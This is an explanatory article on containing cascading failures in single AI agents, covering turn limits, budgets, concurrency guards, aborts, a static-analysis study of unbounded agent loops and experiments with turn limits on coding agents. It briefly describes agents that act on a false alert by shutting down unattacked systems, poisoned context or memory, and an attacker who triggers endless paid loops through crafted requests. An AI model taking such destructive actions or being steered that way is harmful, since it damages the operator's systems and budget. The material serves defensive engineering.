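# Turn limits, concurrency guards and operator-visible status: containing cascading failures in a single AI agent

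## How one fault grows inside a single agent, and the controls that limit it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly selects an action and receives the result. People use agents to edit code, sort mail and query databases. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model its input, carries out the actions it selects and enforces any limits the operator has set. A single-agent system is one agent working for one operator, together with any helper runs the agent starts.

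A fault in such a system can start with something small, such as a late server response or a date in an unexpected format. The agent acts on the result, then on the result of that action, so one late response can lead to dozens of calls or several copies of an email that should have been sent once. Turn limits, concurrency guards and status displays help keep this chain of actions short.

### The agent loop

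Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes the inside of an agent as a model that runs tools over and over until a stop condition holds. Suppose that a small firm's bookkeeper asks an agent to find overdue invoices and email each customer a reminder. The loop then goes like this:

1. The harness puts the request into the context, the text that the model reads on every call. The context also holds standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
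2. The harness sends the context to the model. The model returns a request for the list of unpaid invoices.
3. The harness carries out that request as a tool call, here a query to the accounting system.
4. The harness appends the result to the context, whether the result is a list of invoices or an error message.
5. The harness sends the whole lengthened context back to the model, which asks for the next action, say the first email.
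6. The loop ends when the model returns an answer that requests no tool, or when the harness ends it.

A turn is one model call plus the tool calls it produces. A run is everything from the request until the agent finishes or something stops it. An agent can also start a helper run, a second loop with its own context that handles part of the task and returns its answer as a tool result.

From one call to the next, the model keeps only what is in the context, so a false line there affects later calls as much as a true one. A run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools. If the model keeps requesting them, the run continues until a separate condition in the harness ends it, and some published agent code has no such condition.

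### What makes a failure cascade

The term "cascading failure" comes from the engineering of large online services. Google's chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* defines it as "a failure that grows over time as a result of positive feedback". In its basic example, one copy of a server fails under load and the remaining copies take over its traffic, which makes them more likely to fail too.

Removing the trigger may not end the failure. Google describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then only a small fraction of the servers are healthy. If that fraction is 10 per cent, the traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests per second before the service recovers.

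An agent has feedback by design because each result becomes part of the next input, so harm can build up even when nothing is overloaded. In a single agent, a cascading failure is therefore a fault that causes further faults, so that the total harm exceeds the harm from the first fault alone. The point about recovery also applies, because the accounting system's error messages stay in the context after the system comes back.

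Security engineers also apply the term to agents, but with a different emphasis. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software risks. In December 2025 it released a Top 10 for agents that plan and act across workflows, developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners, which includes Cascading Failures as entry ASI08 (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the list, describes the entry as false signals that "cascaded through automated pipelines with escalating impact", which would fit one agent or many. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the list's co-lead, defines it more narrowly as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across interlinked agents, whose chained actions amplify the harm. In the deck's example, a detection agent mistakes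 harmless network traffic for an attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and automatically shut down systems that nobody was attacking.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) also emphasizes the network, where one agent's unreliable work passes to other agents that reinforce it.

Most of the mechanism survives if turns take the place of agents. The false alert does its damage because whatever comes next in the chain takes it as fact, and a model on turn 5 reads the output of turn 4 in much the same way. The slide on ASI08 even describes false content entering an agent's context or memory and passing for truth in later tasks, which needs only one agent. (That text nearly repeats the slide on memory poisoning, so it may be a copying slip and can't bear much weight.)

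Forged messages between agents, and the question of whose agent is at fault, are mostly not problems for a single agent. Its tool calls also pass through one harness, which can count them and refuse the next one. A network of agents may lack this control. But no second party checks a single agent's work unless somebody adds one.

### Four ways a fault grows

Retries, the most familiar of the four, help when a fault is brief but do harm when it lasts. Google warns against retrying at several layers of a system at once because the attempts multiply. If three layers above a database each make four attempts, one user action may send the database 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. In an agent, suppose the accounting system's client library makes three attempts before reporting a failure, the harness calls the library three times before giving up, and the model requests the tool three times in all because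 it keeps getting errors. The accounting system receives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, but the agent's transcript shows only three.

Programmers fix the number of attempts in the library and the harness, but not how often the model repeats a request. If it spent 50 turns on the same failing query, the accounting system would receive 450 calls. For servers, Google advises separating errors that may be temporary from those that aren't, and never retrying a malformed request. That rule is harder to apply to an agent, because a model can read the error message, correct the request and succeed on the next attempt. A harness that forbade all second attempts would prevent these useful corrections.

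A wrong result that later steps build on is harder to detect. Suppose the agent reads 03/04 as 4 March when the accounting system uses it for 3 April, and so lists forty invoices as overdue that aren't. Every reminder it then sends is consistent with the list. No tool returns an error and the number of turns is normal, so controls that count turns or failures won't catch the mistake.

Checking the work against something outside the model's own output helps. Macedo ranks such checks from deterministic ones, such as a test that passes or fails, down to a second model's opinion and a human's approval, and insists that an agent should never approve its own work. Macedo also reviewed by hand fifty task specifications for agents in the Loop Library, a public collection, and found that 70 per cent relied mainly on deterministic or rule-based checks. Macedo did not run the specifications, so the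 figure does not measure how many wrong results the checks would catch.

The context is where a fault gets expensive. Models read text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Let the starting context be b tokens and let each turn add g tokens. The model reads b tokens on turn 1, b + g on turn 2, and b + (i − 1)g on turn i. Summing over n turns gives the total input:

$$T(n) = nb + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

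The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With b = 10,000 and g = 2,000:

| Turns | Context on the last turn (tokens) | Total input read (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million |
| 200 | 408,000 | 41.8 million |

The model reads about fourteen times as many tokens in a 200-turn run as in a 50-turn run. A fault that adds turns or bulky output therefore increases how much the model must read on each later turn. If a failing tool returns a 50,000-token error log on turn 10 of a 50-turn run, the model reads that log again on each of the remaining 40 turns. This adds 2 million tokens, two-thirds of what it would otherwise have read over the whole run.

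Caching lowers the price of rereading text but not the amount reread. A provider stores the processed form of text that the model has already read and charges less when the model reads it again. If stored tokens cost a tenth of the full price, the 50-turn run would cost about as much as 0.39 million ordinary tokens and the 200-turn run about as much as 4.5 million, so quadrupling the turns would still multiply the cost by more than eleven.

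Compaction reduces the number of tokens processed. The harness replaces older conversation with a summary so that the run fits in the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. A harness that brought the context back to 10,000 tokens after every 50 turns would cut the 200-turn total from 41.8 million to 11.8 million, not counting the calls that write the summaries. However, a summary can leave something out. Macedo describes a more drastic version, the "Ralph loop", which starts with a fresh context on each iteration and keeps all progress in files. This removes the accumulated conversation, but a wrong entry in one of the files remains after every restart.

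Side effects are the changes a tool call makes outside the agent, such as sending a message, deleting a row or making a payment. Suppose the mail server accepts a reminder but its confirmation arrives too late. The harness records a failure and tries again, and the customer gets a second copy. If the layers of retries described above applied to the mail tool, the customer could get as many as 27 copies. Repeated attempts to read an invoice waste money, but repeated reminders annoy the customer and can't be unsent.

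Engineers call an operation idempotent when doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Sending an invoice reminder isn't idempotent, because the customer gets a second email, though marking the invoice "reminded" is. The usual remedy is to give each intended action a unique key so that the receiving service can discard duplicates, but the service has to support this. Lost records can also cause repeats. If compaction drops the line recording that the email went out, the model may send it again.

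These routes reinforce one another. For example, a late confirmation causes retries, the errors lengthen the context, the harness compacts it, the summary omits a sent message, and the agent sends it again. Google describes a similar chain in a web service, where badly tuned memory management slows requests, which leads to a smaller cache and eventually to failed health checks. It notes that engineers are unlikely to work out the full chain during the outage. An operator watching an agent is probably no better able to do so, so it helps to have controls that work before anyone has found the cause.

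### The controls

A turn limit is a fixed maximum number of turns, after which the harness ends the run. It requires no judgement about whether the agent is making progress, so it works on faults that nobody foresaw, but for the same reason it can end a run that was about to succeed. Experiments on coding agents have measured this tradeoff. Macedo prefers to end a run when the goal is met, progress stops or the budget is spent, rather than at "an invented number". That seems right as the ordinary way to finish, but a turn limit is still worth having as a backstop because checks on goals and progress can be wrong.

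A limit is effective only if the harness enforces it and it covers the whole path being repeated. For example, if the main run may take 50 turns and starts a helper run on each one, and each helper may also take 50 turns, the helpers can take 2,500 turns in total without any run exceeding its limit.

A budget is a maximum on the tokens, money or elapsed time a run can use. It stops a run that takes few turns but uses a lot in each one. For time limits, Google recommends that each server pass its remaining time to the next. For example, a server that has 30 seconds to answer and has used 7 gives the next server 23. Helper runs should likewise get only what remains of the budget, because giving each helper a fresh allowance would recreate the 2,500-turn problem with tokens, money or time.

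A concurrency guard limits how many runs may be active at once, or keeps two runs from using the same state. Without one, two runs of the invoice agent could both read "not yet reminded" and each send the customer a reminder. Macedo mentions giving coding agents separate working copies of the code so they can work in parallel without interfering with each other. Concurrency guards don't help when a single run goes wrong on its own.

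A loop detector issues a warning or stops the agent when recent tool calls repeat without progress. It can act much earlier than a turn limit, for example on the third identical query rather than the fiftieth turn. Progress is hard to define, because an agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished also repeats the same call.

An abort is a stop that the harness or operating system carries out, whether or not the model cooperates. Typing "stop" into the conversation only adds text to the context, so it works only if the model then requests no more tools. An abort also has to stop any helper runs and commands that the run started and that are still in progress, though it cannot undo completed actions, such as sending an email. Google gives similar advice for servers, where cancelling a request should also cancel all the downstream requests it triggered.

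Operator-visible status is what the person responsible for a run can see while it is active: its state, progress, spending and current action. Sotiropoulos lists throttles and rate limits among the ways to contain damage, and tells developers not to run agents without telemetry, the measurements that feed such a display. People can still misread those measurements. Google notes that engineers can mistake a rising retry rate during an outage for a symptom, when the retries are making the outage worse.

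Turn limits, budgets, concurrency guards and loop detectors that stop the run all work without a person once somebody has set them and the harness enforces them. A detector that only warns helps only if whoever receives the warning, whether a person or the model, acts on it. The harness can abort a run automatically when it crosses a limit, but in every other case a person has to order the abort. Status is therefore useful only to a person who is watching and has a working abort within reach. That person also needs enough time to act. At five seconds a turn, a 50-turn run lasts a little over four minutes, which may be long enough for an attentive operator to step in, but a single call can be enough to delete a database.

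## Loops without an effective limit in 6,549 agent repositories

A turn limit can end a run only if it is in the right place in the code. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 published agent projects for loops that no such limit covers. They call these "infinite agentic loops", meaning paths through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or further runs without an effective bound. Despite the name, such a loop can end normally, and presumably does most of the time, but nothing in the code guarantees that it will.

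The search found 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 projects. Two examples come from code where one agent repeats its own model calls.

### Two loops from published code

A project called LiteRAG contains a planner, a piece of code that asks a model for a plan and has to parse the reply, meaning convert its text into a form the program can use. In plain words, the code does this:

1. It starts an outer loop that repeats for as long as a variable called "success" is false.
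2. Inside that, it starts an inner loop with the same condition.
3. It asks the model for a plan and tries to parse the reply.
4. If parsing fails, it discards the error and returns to step 3.
5. If parsing works but the code rejects the plan, it sets "success" back to false, which leads to the same model call again.

Nothing counts the attempts. If the model keeps answering a request with a plan in the wrong format, the program keeps requesting new paid replies until a person kills it or something outside it fails. The program discards the error, so the code that called the planner never receives it and can't intervene either.

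A counter has to start before the outer loop and go up by one at every model call, and both loops have to end when it reaches its maximum. Limiting the inner loop to three attempts isn't enough, because each rejected plan would start that loop again with three new attempts.

The other example is a customer-service assistant that NVIDIA offers as one of its blueprints. NVIDIA's *AI virtual assistant for customer service* describes the blueprint as reference code for enterprise developers to build on. One function in it begins with a loop whose condition is always true. Each time the loop runs, the function sends the model the conversation and a list of tools. If the reply contains neither a tool request nor any text, the function adds the message "Respond with a real output." in the user's name and repeats the loop. It returns any other reply, which ends the loop.

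Only empty replies keep this loop going, and a tool request ends it, although Hou and colleagues classify it as a tool-call loop. Asking again after one empty reply is sensible, but it becomes dangerous when the cause persists, such as something in the conversation that makes the model return nothing every time. Suppose the conversation is 10,000 tokens long and each attempt adds a 10-token message. After a thousand attempts, the model has processed about 15 million tokens, but the conversation has grown to only about 20,000, so the context window won't stop the loop any time soon. At five seconds a call, those thousand attempts take less than an hour and a half.

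Almost the same loop, with the same added message, appears in *Build a Customer Support Bot*, LangChain's tutorial for its framework LangGraph. (A framework is a library of ready-made harness code.) LangGraph is central to NVIDIA's assistant, according to WWT's *The Power of NVIDIA NIM*, so NVIDIA's developers may well have started from the tutorial. If so, some of the 68 failures could be copies of one oversight rather than separate mistakes.

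### How the search worked

Hou and colleagues searched GitHub, a public code-sharing site, for Python projects that used any of eight agent frameworks and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). They excluded the frameworks themselves, tutorials and isolated examples, and kept only projects with concrete agent logic, such as code that registers tools or starts a run. The projects they kept contain 33.41 million lines of code.

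IAL-Scan, the tool built to search the repositories, is a static analyser, which examines code without running it. It first translates each project into a common set of facts that record which conditions keep a loop going, which operations call a model or tool, what adds to the conversation or other stored data, and what limits and exits exist.

The translation matters because many agent loops contain no loop statement. A LangGraph developer can declare that the step "assistant" leads to "tools" and that "tools" leads back to "assistant", and the framework repeats them. When Hou and colleagues turned off the rules that describe such framework behaviour, the number of final reports rose from 74 to 276, while the number of confirmed failures among them fell from 68 to 61.

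IAL-Scan then connects the facts into a graph, with an arrow from each operation to whatever can follow it, and looks for loops. It filters out those with a harmless purpose, such as fetching a long list one page at a time. For each remaining loop, it identifies what determines whether the loop repeats: a fixed counter, the model's reply, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program.

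The last step is to check whether a limit covers the path. An exit that depends on the model doesn't count as a limit. In the bisheng project, for example, a loop continues as long as the model's replies carry the status "tool_calls", and each web-search request makes the conversation longer. The model can end the loop by answering without a search, but the program can't force it to.

A real limit in the wrong place doesn't count either. Suppose a program reruns an agent until an evaluator approves the result. A cap of ten turns on the agent limits each attempt, but not the number of attempts. A framework's default limit counts if it applies to the repeated path.

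These steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. The language model GPT-5.5 then read excerpts of the code and discarded candidates that, for instance, had a firm limit or appeared only in tests, leaving 74. It could not add candidates.

Two of the authors independently read all 74 cases. They confirmed a failure if the code contained a repeated path through model, tool, agent or workflow calls, continuing depended on run-time results, and no strong limit covered the path. They agreed on 70 cases (94.6 per cent) and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 failures and found 6 false alarms, a precision of 91.9 per cent. All six false alarms were real loops with limits that IAL-Scan had failed to trace, such as a counter kept outside the body of the loop.

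### What the 68 failures have in common

| Pattern | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool-call loops without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats between several agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

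The 14 chats need more than one agent, and some failures in the last two rows may too. Retries and tool-call loops, which make up 33 of the 68 failures, can occur with a single agent.

Hou and colleagues also labelled each failure with every cause that applied. A tool's result controlled the retry in 28 cases, and the model controlled when the loop ended in 26. The code had no exit in 23 cases, and 21 involved a workflow cycle without a verified limit. Growing stored data made 19 cases worse, and in 17 a tool led back into the agent. These six causes account for 134 labels, about two per failure. A seventh label, "missing strong bound", applies to all 68 failures because it was a condition for confirming one.

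The listed impacts are also judgements about what could happen. Hou and colleagues concluded that 65 of the loops could run up model charges and tie up the model service, and that 19 could fill the context window.

LangGraph accounts for 23 failures and AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for conversations between agents, for 22. Neither is necessarily riskier than the others, because Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework. These two may be the most popular.

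### What the built-in limits count

LangGraph, AutoGen, LangChain's own agent library, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK already have ways to limit a loop. But the frameworks count different things, and a limit restricts only the things counted.

LangGraph's limit applies to "super-steps". LangChain's *Graphs* defines a super-step as one pass over the graph's nodes, which are ordinary functions, such as one that calls the model. Nodes that run in parallel share a step. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a post on LangChain's forum, nirgi asked why a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had not reached a limit of 50. Another user worked out from the source code that each model call takes one step and each round of tool calls takes one more, however many tools run in it, so the run had used only about 34 steps.

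The same user gave a formula for how many model calls fit under a limit. Hooks are extra functions that a developer can attach before or after each model call, and some kinds become nodes of their own. If L is the limit and h is the number of such hooks around each model call, the number of model calls N satisfies

$$N \le \frac{L}{h+2}$$

With a limit of 25 steps and no hooks, an agent gets 12 model calls. If a developer adds one hook before each model call and one after it, the agent gets 6 calls with the same limit. The limit doesn't cap the number of tool calls within a step, so if a model requests forty invoice reminders together, sending them all takes one step.

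In October 2025, the default recursion limit was 25 in the then-new version of LangChain's agent library, which runs on LangGraph, according to an error message UK59 quoted in *How to set recursion_limit for create_agent (v1)?*. The default may have changed since. LangChain's more recent guide to the error, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, mentions a default but doesn't give its value. The guide lists a cycle between nodes as the usual cause and shows developers of complex graphs how to raise the limit, using 1,000 as an example. That limit would allow about 500 model calls in a simple agent. Experiments are needed to determine how large a limit should be.

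The OpenAI Agents SDK's limit is closer to a count of turns as defined here. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a framework that runs the agent loop and raises an error if the run exceeds "max_turns". The default was 10 in version 0.6.0, according to Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party reference. An OpenAI developer guide also titled *Running agents* calls an entire run one "application-level turn", so "one turn" could mean one model call or dozens.

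LangChain also has separate limits on model calls and tool calls, but developers have to add these limits themselves. Outside the large frameworks, Narrative's *Max Iterations Exceeded* describes a cap on rounds of model calls in the company's agent product.

| Software | Default | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 25 in October 2025 | Super-steps | Error |
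| LangChain call limits | None until a developer adds one | Model calls or tool calls | Can end the run normally and keep partial results |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 in version 0.6.0 | Turns | Error |
| Narrative | Configured for each run | Rounds of model calls | Error |

A default turn limit can vary between agents. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a tool that computes each agent's limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed.

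The harm also depends on what happens when the agent reaches the limit. When LangGraph raises its error, the calling program doesn't get the unfinished result unless the developer has arranged to save it along the way. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows one remedy, tracking the remaining steps and returning the partial result before they run out. Without something like this, an invoice agent could send twelve reminders, hit the limit and leave no record of who received one. If the operator then restarted it from the beginning, those twelve customers could get a second reminder.

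The limit a developer sets may not be the one in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf had set LangGraph's limit to 100. This worked on a local machine, but on LangChain's hosting service the program still stopped at 25. Stopping too early is safer than stopping too late, but a developer who had chosen 10 and got the default of 25 might not notice until something went wrong. A short test with a deliberately endless loop, run in the environment where the agent will operate, would reveal the problem.

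### Why a default can miss an inner loop

In the tutorial, the "real output" loop runs inside a single LangGraph node because the whole loop is in one function. LangGraph can't count a super-step as finished until that function returns, so a thousand empty replies would all occur within one step and never trigger the limit of 25. Other graph libraries can have the same gap. One Rust library, whose source code is on Docs.rs, checks the step count against the limit only between super-steps.

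There are at least two ways to close the gap. The function could stop after three empty replies, which would permit at most 36 model calls in a simple graph that allows 12 visits to the assistant. Or it could return the empty reply and let the graph lead back to the assistant, so that each new attempt uses a step.

A framework's limit can also fail to cover a loop that surrounds it, as in the evaluator example. The surrounding code might even catch the error that the limit raises and start the run again.

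Hou and colleagues want frameworks to enforce limits at the level where the repetition arises, pass budgets along the whole path, and warn developers about cycles that no limit covers. This would help with cycles that the framework manages itself. A loop inside a developer's own function is harder to limit, because the framework can't distinguish it from any other function that hasn't finished. A counter at the point where every model call leaves the program would stop both the LiteRAG planner and the NVIDIA assistant, wherever their loops were. So would a time limit on the whole process, as long as the operating system enforces it.

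### How much the count can show

Daniel Vaughan's *Infinite Agentic Loops* (2026), a blog post about limits in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, presents the study as the first large-scale evidence of how widespread the problem is. IAL-Scan found a particular fault, confirmed by two readers, in 47 of 6,549 projects, or 0.7 per cent. This figure doesn't measure the share of agents that run away, let alone the share of runs in which they do.

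The reported number of faulty projects is probably an undercount. To look for missed failures, Hou and colleagues gave the 264 projects with candidates to Codex and also had GPT-5.5 read their files one by one. Two authors reviewed the 239 places that only these methods had flagged and confirmed 7 more failures. The team did not search the other 6,285 projects this way. Even among the 264, Codex ran out of time or failed on 75, and the file-by-file method opened only 12,958 of 34,634 files.

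GPT-5.5 may also have discarded real failures when it cut the 340 candidates to 74. In two more runs on the same candidates, it kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. Hou and colleagues describe no manual review of the 266 candidates it removed in the main run, so the number of real failures among them is unknown. The sample also excluded projects in other languages and projects built without any of the eight frameworks.

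However, some of the 68 may be less dangerous than they look. The reviewers read the code but did not run it, so they established that a loop could continue, not that it ever had. A hosting service might cut off long requests, or an account might have a spending cap, and neither would show in the repository.

Some of the 23 LangGraph failures may also have an effective limit. LangGraph's default limit should stop an ordinary cycle between nodes with an error after a few dozen steps, and IAL-Scan is supposed to treat such a cycle as covered. The default can't stop a loop inside a single node, but Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 failures are of that kind.

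Counts like these also depend heavily on what a scanner looks for. Ning, Zhang and Wang (2024) used a different tool, Agentable, which looks for many kinds of defect, and found 889 defects in 84 agent projects. That is more than ten per project, whereas IAL-Scan found about one failure per hundred projects.

For an agent that strangers can use, how often a fault occurs by accident may not be the right measure. Hou and colleagues consider an attacker who can send the agent requests or documents but can't change its code. If that attacker finds a request for which LiteRAG's planner never gets a usable plan, they can trigger at will a fault that ordinary users hardly ever meet.

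The study also leaves out agents that make no progress for reasons that don't show in the code. An agent with a working limit of 50 turns can send the same failing query 50 times, and IAL-Scan would correctly report that the loop has a limit. Stopping the agent before it reaches that limit requires a loop detector.

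## Turn and cost limits tested on coding agents

A turn limit ends any run that reaches it, whether the agent is stuck or one edit away from finishing. To choose a limit, an operator needs to know how many successes it would cut off and how much wasted work it would prevent.

Suppose an operator gives an agent 100 tasks with a limit of 100 turns each. The agent solves 57 of them by turn 40 and 3 more by turn 100. It uses all 100 turns on each of the other 40 without solving them. Cutting the limit to 40 turns would lose 3 solutions and save 2,400 turns on the 40 unsolved tasks. It would also save the turns the agent used after turn 40 on the 3 tasks it solved late.

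Lowering the limit from 100 turns to 40 removes 60 per cent of the turns on a hopeless task, but it saves a larger share of the tokens because the model rereads the most text in the last turns of a run. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn, as in the earlier example, a run that stops at turn 40 reads 1.96 million tokens instead of 10.9 million, a saving of 82 per cent.

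The operator saves at least 800 turns for each solution lost. At 10 cents a turn that is $80, which isn't worth it if a programmer then has to spend a day on the bug. The operator also can't keep only the three runs that would succeed later, because all 43 unfinished runs may look much alike at turn 40.

Most measurements come from coding agents, because tests can check automatically whether a run succeeded. Many use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its edits, called a patch, solve the task. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

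### Quick successes and slow failures in 2024

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave an early coding agent a budget of $4 per task. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 286 of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 12.5 per cent. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps and cost a median of $1.21, while unsuccessful runs took a mean of 21 steps and cost a mean of $2.52. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against means.

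The agent finished 93 per cent of its successful runs before exhausting its budget, but only 69 per cent of all runs. If both percentages refer to the full benchmark, about 710 runs exhausted the budget, and only about 20 of them, or 3 per cent, produced a correct patch, compared with 17 per cent of the runs that ended within budget.

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues suspected that a larger budget would not help much. Part of the reason may be that mistakes led to more mistakes. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually working, but this fell to 57.2 per cent after one failed edit. A language model sorted 248 unsuccessful runs by cause and attributed 23.4 per cent of them to cascades of failed edits.

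### Fixed limits and reminders

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested limits directly on stronger models. They ran Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 in the same harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, first with no turn limit. They then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's own run lengths (44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude). After every tool call, the harness showed the model how many turns it had left.

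In two other settings, the agent started with a lower limit and received one extension of extra turns if it had not finished. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks the agent solved and the total cost.

| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75, $585 | 63, $408 | 62, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 50th, extended once to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |
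| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
| 25th, extended once to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |

Gao and Peng call the 75th percentile the "sweet spot" among the fixed limits. With Claude, it saved $138 but lost four solutions, a saving of about $35 per lost solution. With GPT 4.1, the saving was about $25 per lost solution. An hour of a programmer's time probably costs more than either, so if somebody has to fix the bug anyway, these savings don't obviously justify the limit. Gemini is the exception, since it cost $278 less with the limit and solved two more tasks.

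However, Gao and Peng ran each setting only once, and a model that attempts the same 100 tasks twice will rarely solve the same number. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, estimated that detecting a two-point change by comparing separate runs takes about 1,200 tasks with two runs each, which is more tasks than SWE-bench Verified contains. Gemini's gain from 63 to 65 could easily be chance, but its fall to 26 under the strictest limit is far too large to be chance.

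Gao and Peng also counted how many of the unlimited runs had succeeded within each limit. Subtracting one count from the next shows how often runs of different lengths succeeded.

| Length of the unlimited run | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the 25th percentile | 24 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 24 of 29 |
| 25th to 50th | 22 of 25 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| 50th to 75th | 17 of 23 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
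| Above the 75th | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Short runs still did better, as they had in 2024, but 29 of the 74 longest runs (39 per cent) ended in a correct patch. An operator who cut off all the long runs would have lost those patches.

By the same counts, a limit at the 25th percentile that Claude didn't know about would have let it solve only 24 tasks, compared with 60 with reminders. Gao and Peng attribute the difference to the reminders. The reminders probably do explain much of it, since a model that knows it has five turns left can stop exploring and finish the patch. But they may not explain all of it, because the 60 comes from new runs, in which the harness allowed up to three attempts at a task if the agent produced no patch, while the 24 comes from cutting off recorded runs.

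In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), one harness allowed 120 commands per request and included the number already used in each result. Without that count, the agents tended to use all 120 commands exploring and submit nothing.

A limit can also change how the agent works. On one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, Gemini with no limit misread the first error message. It spent dozens of turns rewriting the wrong code, caused new errors, tried to fix those, and failed after 82 turns. With the 75th-percentile limit, it found the cause and solved the task in 35 turns. When Gao and Peng repeated the task ten times with each setting, the agent succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it, but ten runs each are too few to rule out chance.

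### Extending a limit once

The extension was small. Claude, for example, started with 44 turns and got 8 more if it needed them, so its maximum was 52, the same as the fixed 50th-percentile limit. Extendable limits cost 6 to 24 per cent less than fixed limits with the same maximum, and the number of tasks solved differed by at most three.

The saving probably comes from the reminder, which shows a smaller number at the start and leads the model to finish sooner. Gao and Peng argue instead that a high fixed limit gives easy tasks more turns than they need. That can't be the whole explanation, because a limit doesn't make an agent use all its turns. A task that takes 20 turns costs the same under a limit of 44 or 52.

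One of their examples supports this. On a task from Django, a web framework, Claude with a fixed limit of 64 turns spent more than 30 of them writing and repairing a test script for 15 classes at once and never produced a patch. With 52 turns and an extension of 12, it edited the classes one by one and used the extra turns for final checks. In ten repeats, however, Claude succeeded only four times with the extendable limit and twice with the fixed one.

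An extension takes little work to add, but it may not help much if the model doesn't respond to reminders. The operator should also budget for the extended limit, since any run might use it.

### Stopping on evidence of progress

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, tried to decide when to stop an agent based on whether its patch works, which a turn count does not measure. Their method stores summaries of tasks that an agent has solved. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the summary of the most similar task and shows it to the model. After each edit or test, the model gives a confidence score for its patch, and the run ends early if the score is high enough. If an agent writes several candidate patches, a very low score can also stop it from writing more.

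Guo and colleagues tested EET on all 500 Verified tasks, with three agents and two models. Their baseline was Gao and Peng's extendable turn limit, starting at the 25th percentile and rising to the 50th. They counted each tool call as a turn. On average, EET cut costs by 31.8 per cent and raised the solve rate by 2.7 percentage points. The turn limit cut costs by 41.4 per cent but lowered the solve rate by 10.7 points.

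These averages cover different agents because Guo and colleagues could not apply the turn limit to one of the three, Agentless, which follows a fixed workflow with no agent loop. Agentless accounts for nearly all of EET's gain in solved tasks. On the other two agents, EET's average saving was 25.9 per cent and its gain only 0.35 points. The baseline was also the stricter of Gao and Peng's two extendable limits, which had lost 5 to 11 tasks per hundred in Gao and Peng's own experiments. EET still does better, but a fairer test would have included the more generous limit.

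When Guo and colleagues removed the stored examples from one agent and let it decide when to stop based on its confidence alone, its solve rate fell by 10.4 percentage points.

Yang, Xue and colleagues studied a simpler signal, the agent's own tests. They replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of eight models and scored intermediate patches with the hidden tests. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B in the small harness mini-SWE-agent, the agent's own tests passed at some point in 60 per cent of runs. After the first pass, the agent ran another 18 commands on average, which accounted for 42 per cent of those runs' cost. In at least 80 per cent of cases, it then submitted the patch it already had.

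A rule that stopped the agent once its tests had passed twice on the same patch saved 22.8 per cent in 386 new runs. The solve rate fell by 1.0 percentage point, though the true drop could be more than 2 points. Passing the agent's own tests doesn't prove that a patch is correct, since the hidden tests failed in about 30 per cent of the runs in which the agent's tests had passed.

Asking the agent whether it had finished was no substitute for a turn or cost limit. When its tests first passed, the agent offered to submit in only 6 to 7 per cent of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, its patch was already correct.

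The rule also doesn't limit runs that never pass a test, which are expensive. With perfect hindsight, an operator could have saved 75 per cent of the cost of the Qwen runs without losing a solution. About half of that saving would have come from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch was correct, and the rest from abandoning the 30 per cent of runs that never succeeded. Nobody has this information during a run, so an agent still needs a limit that applies even when no test passes.

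*TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller outside the agent that learns from completed tasks. When a run looks like a failure loop, the controller first redirects the agent and only later stops it. It leaves uncertain cases alone, but it can still mistake a difficult, productive task for a loop.

### Counting turns or counting money

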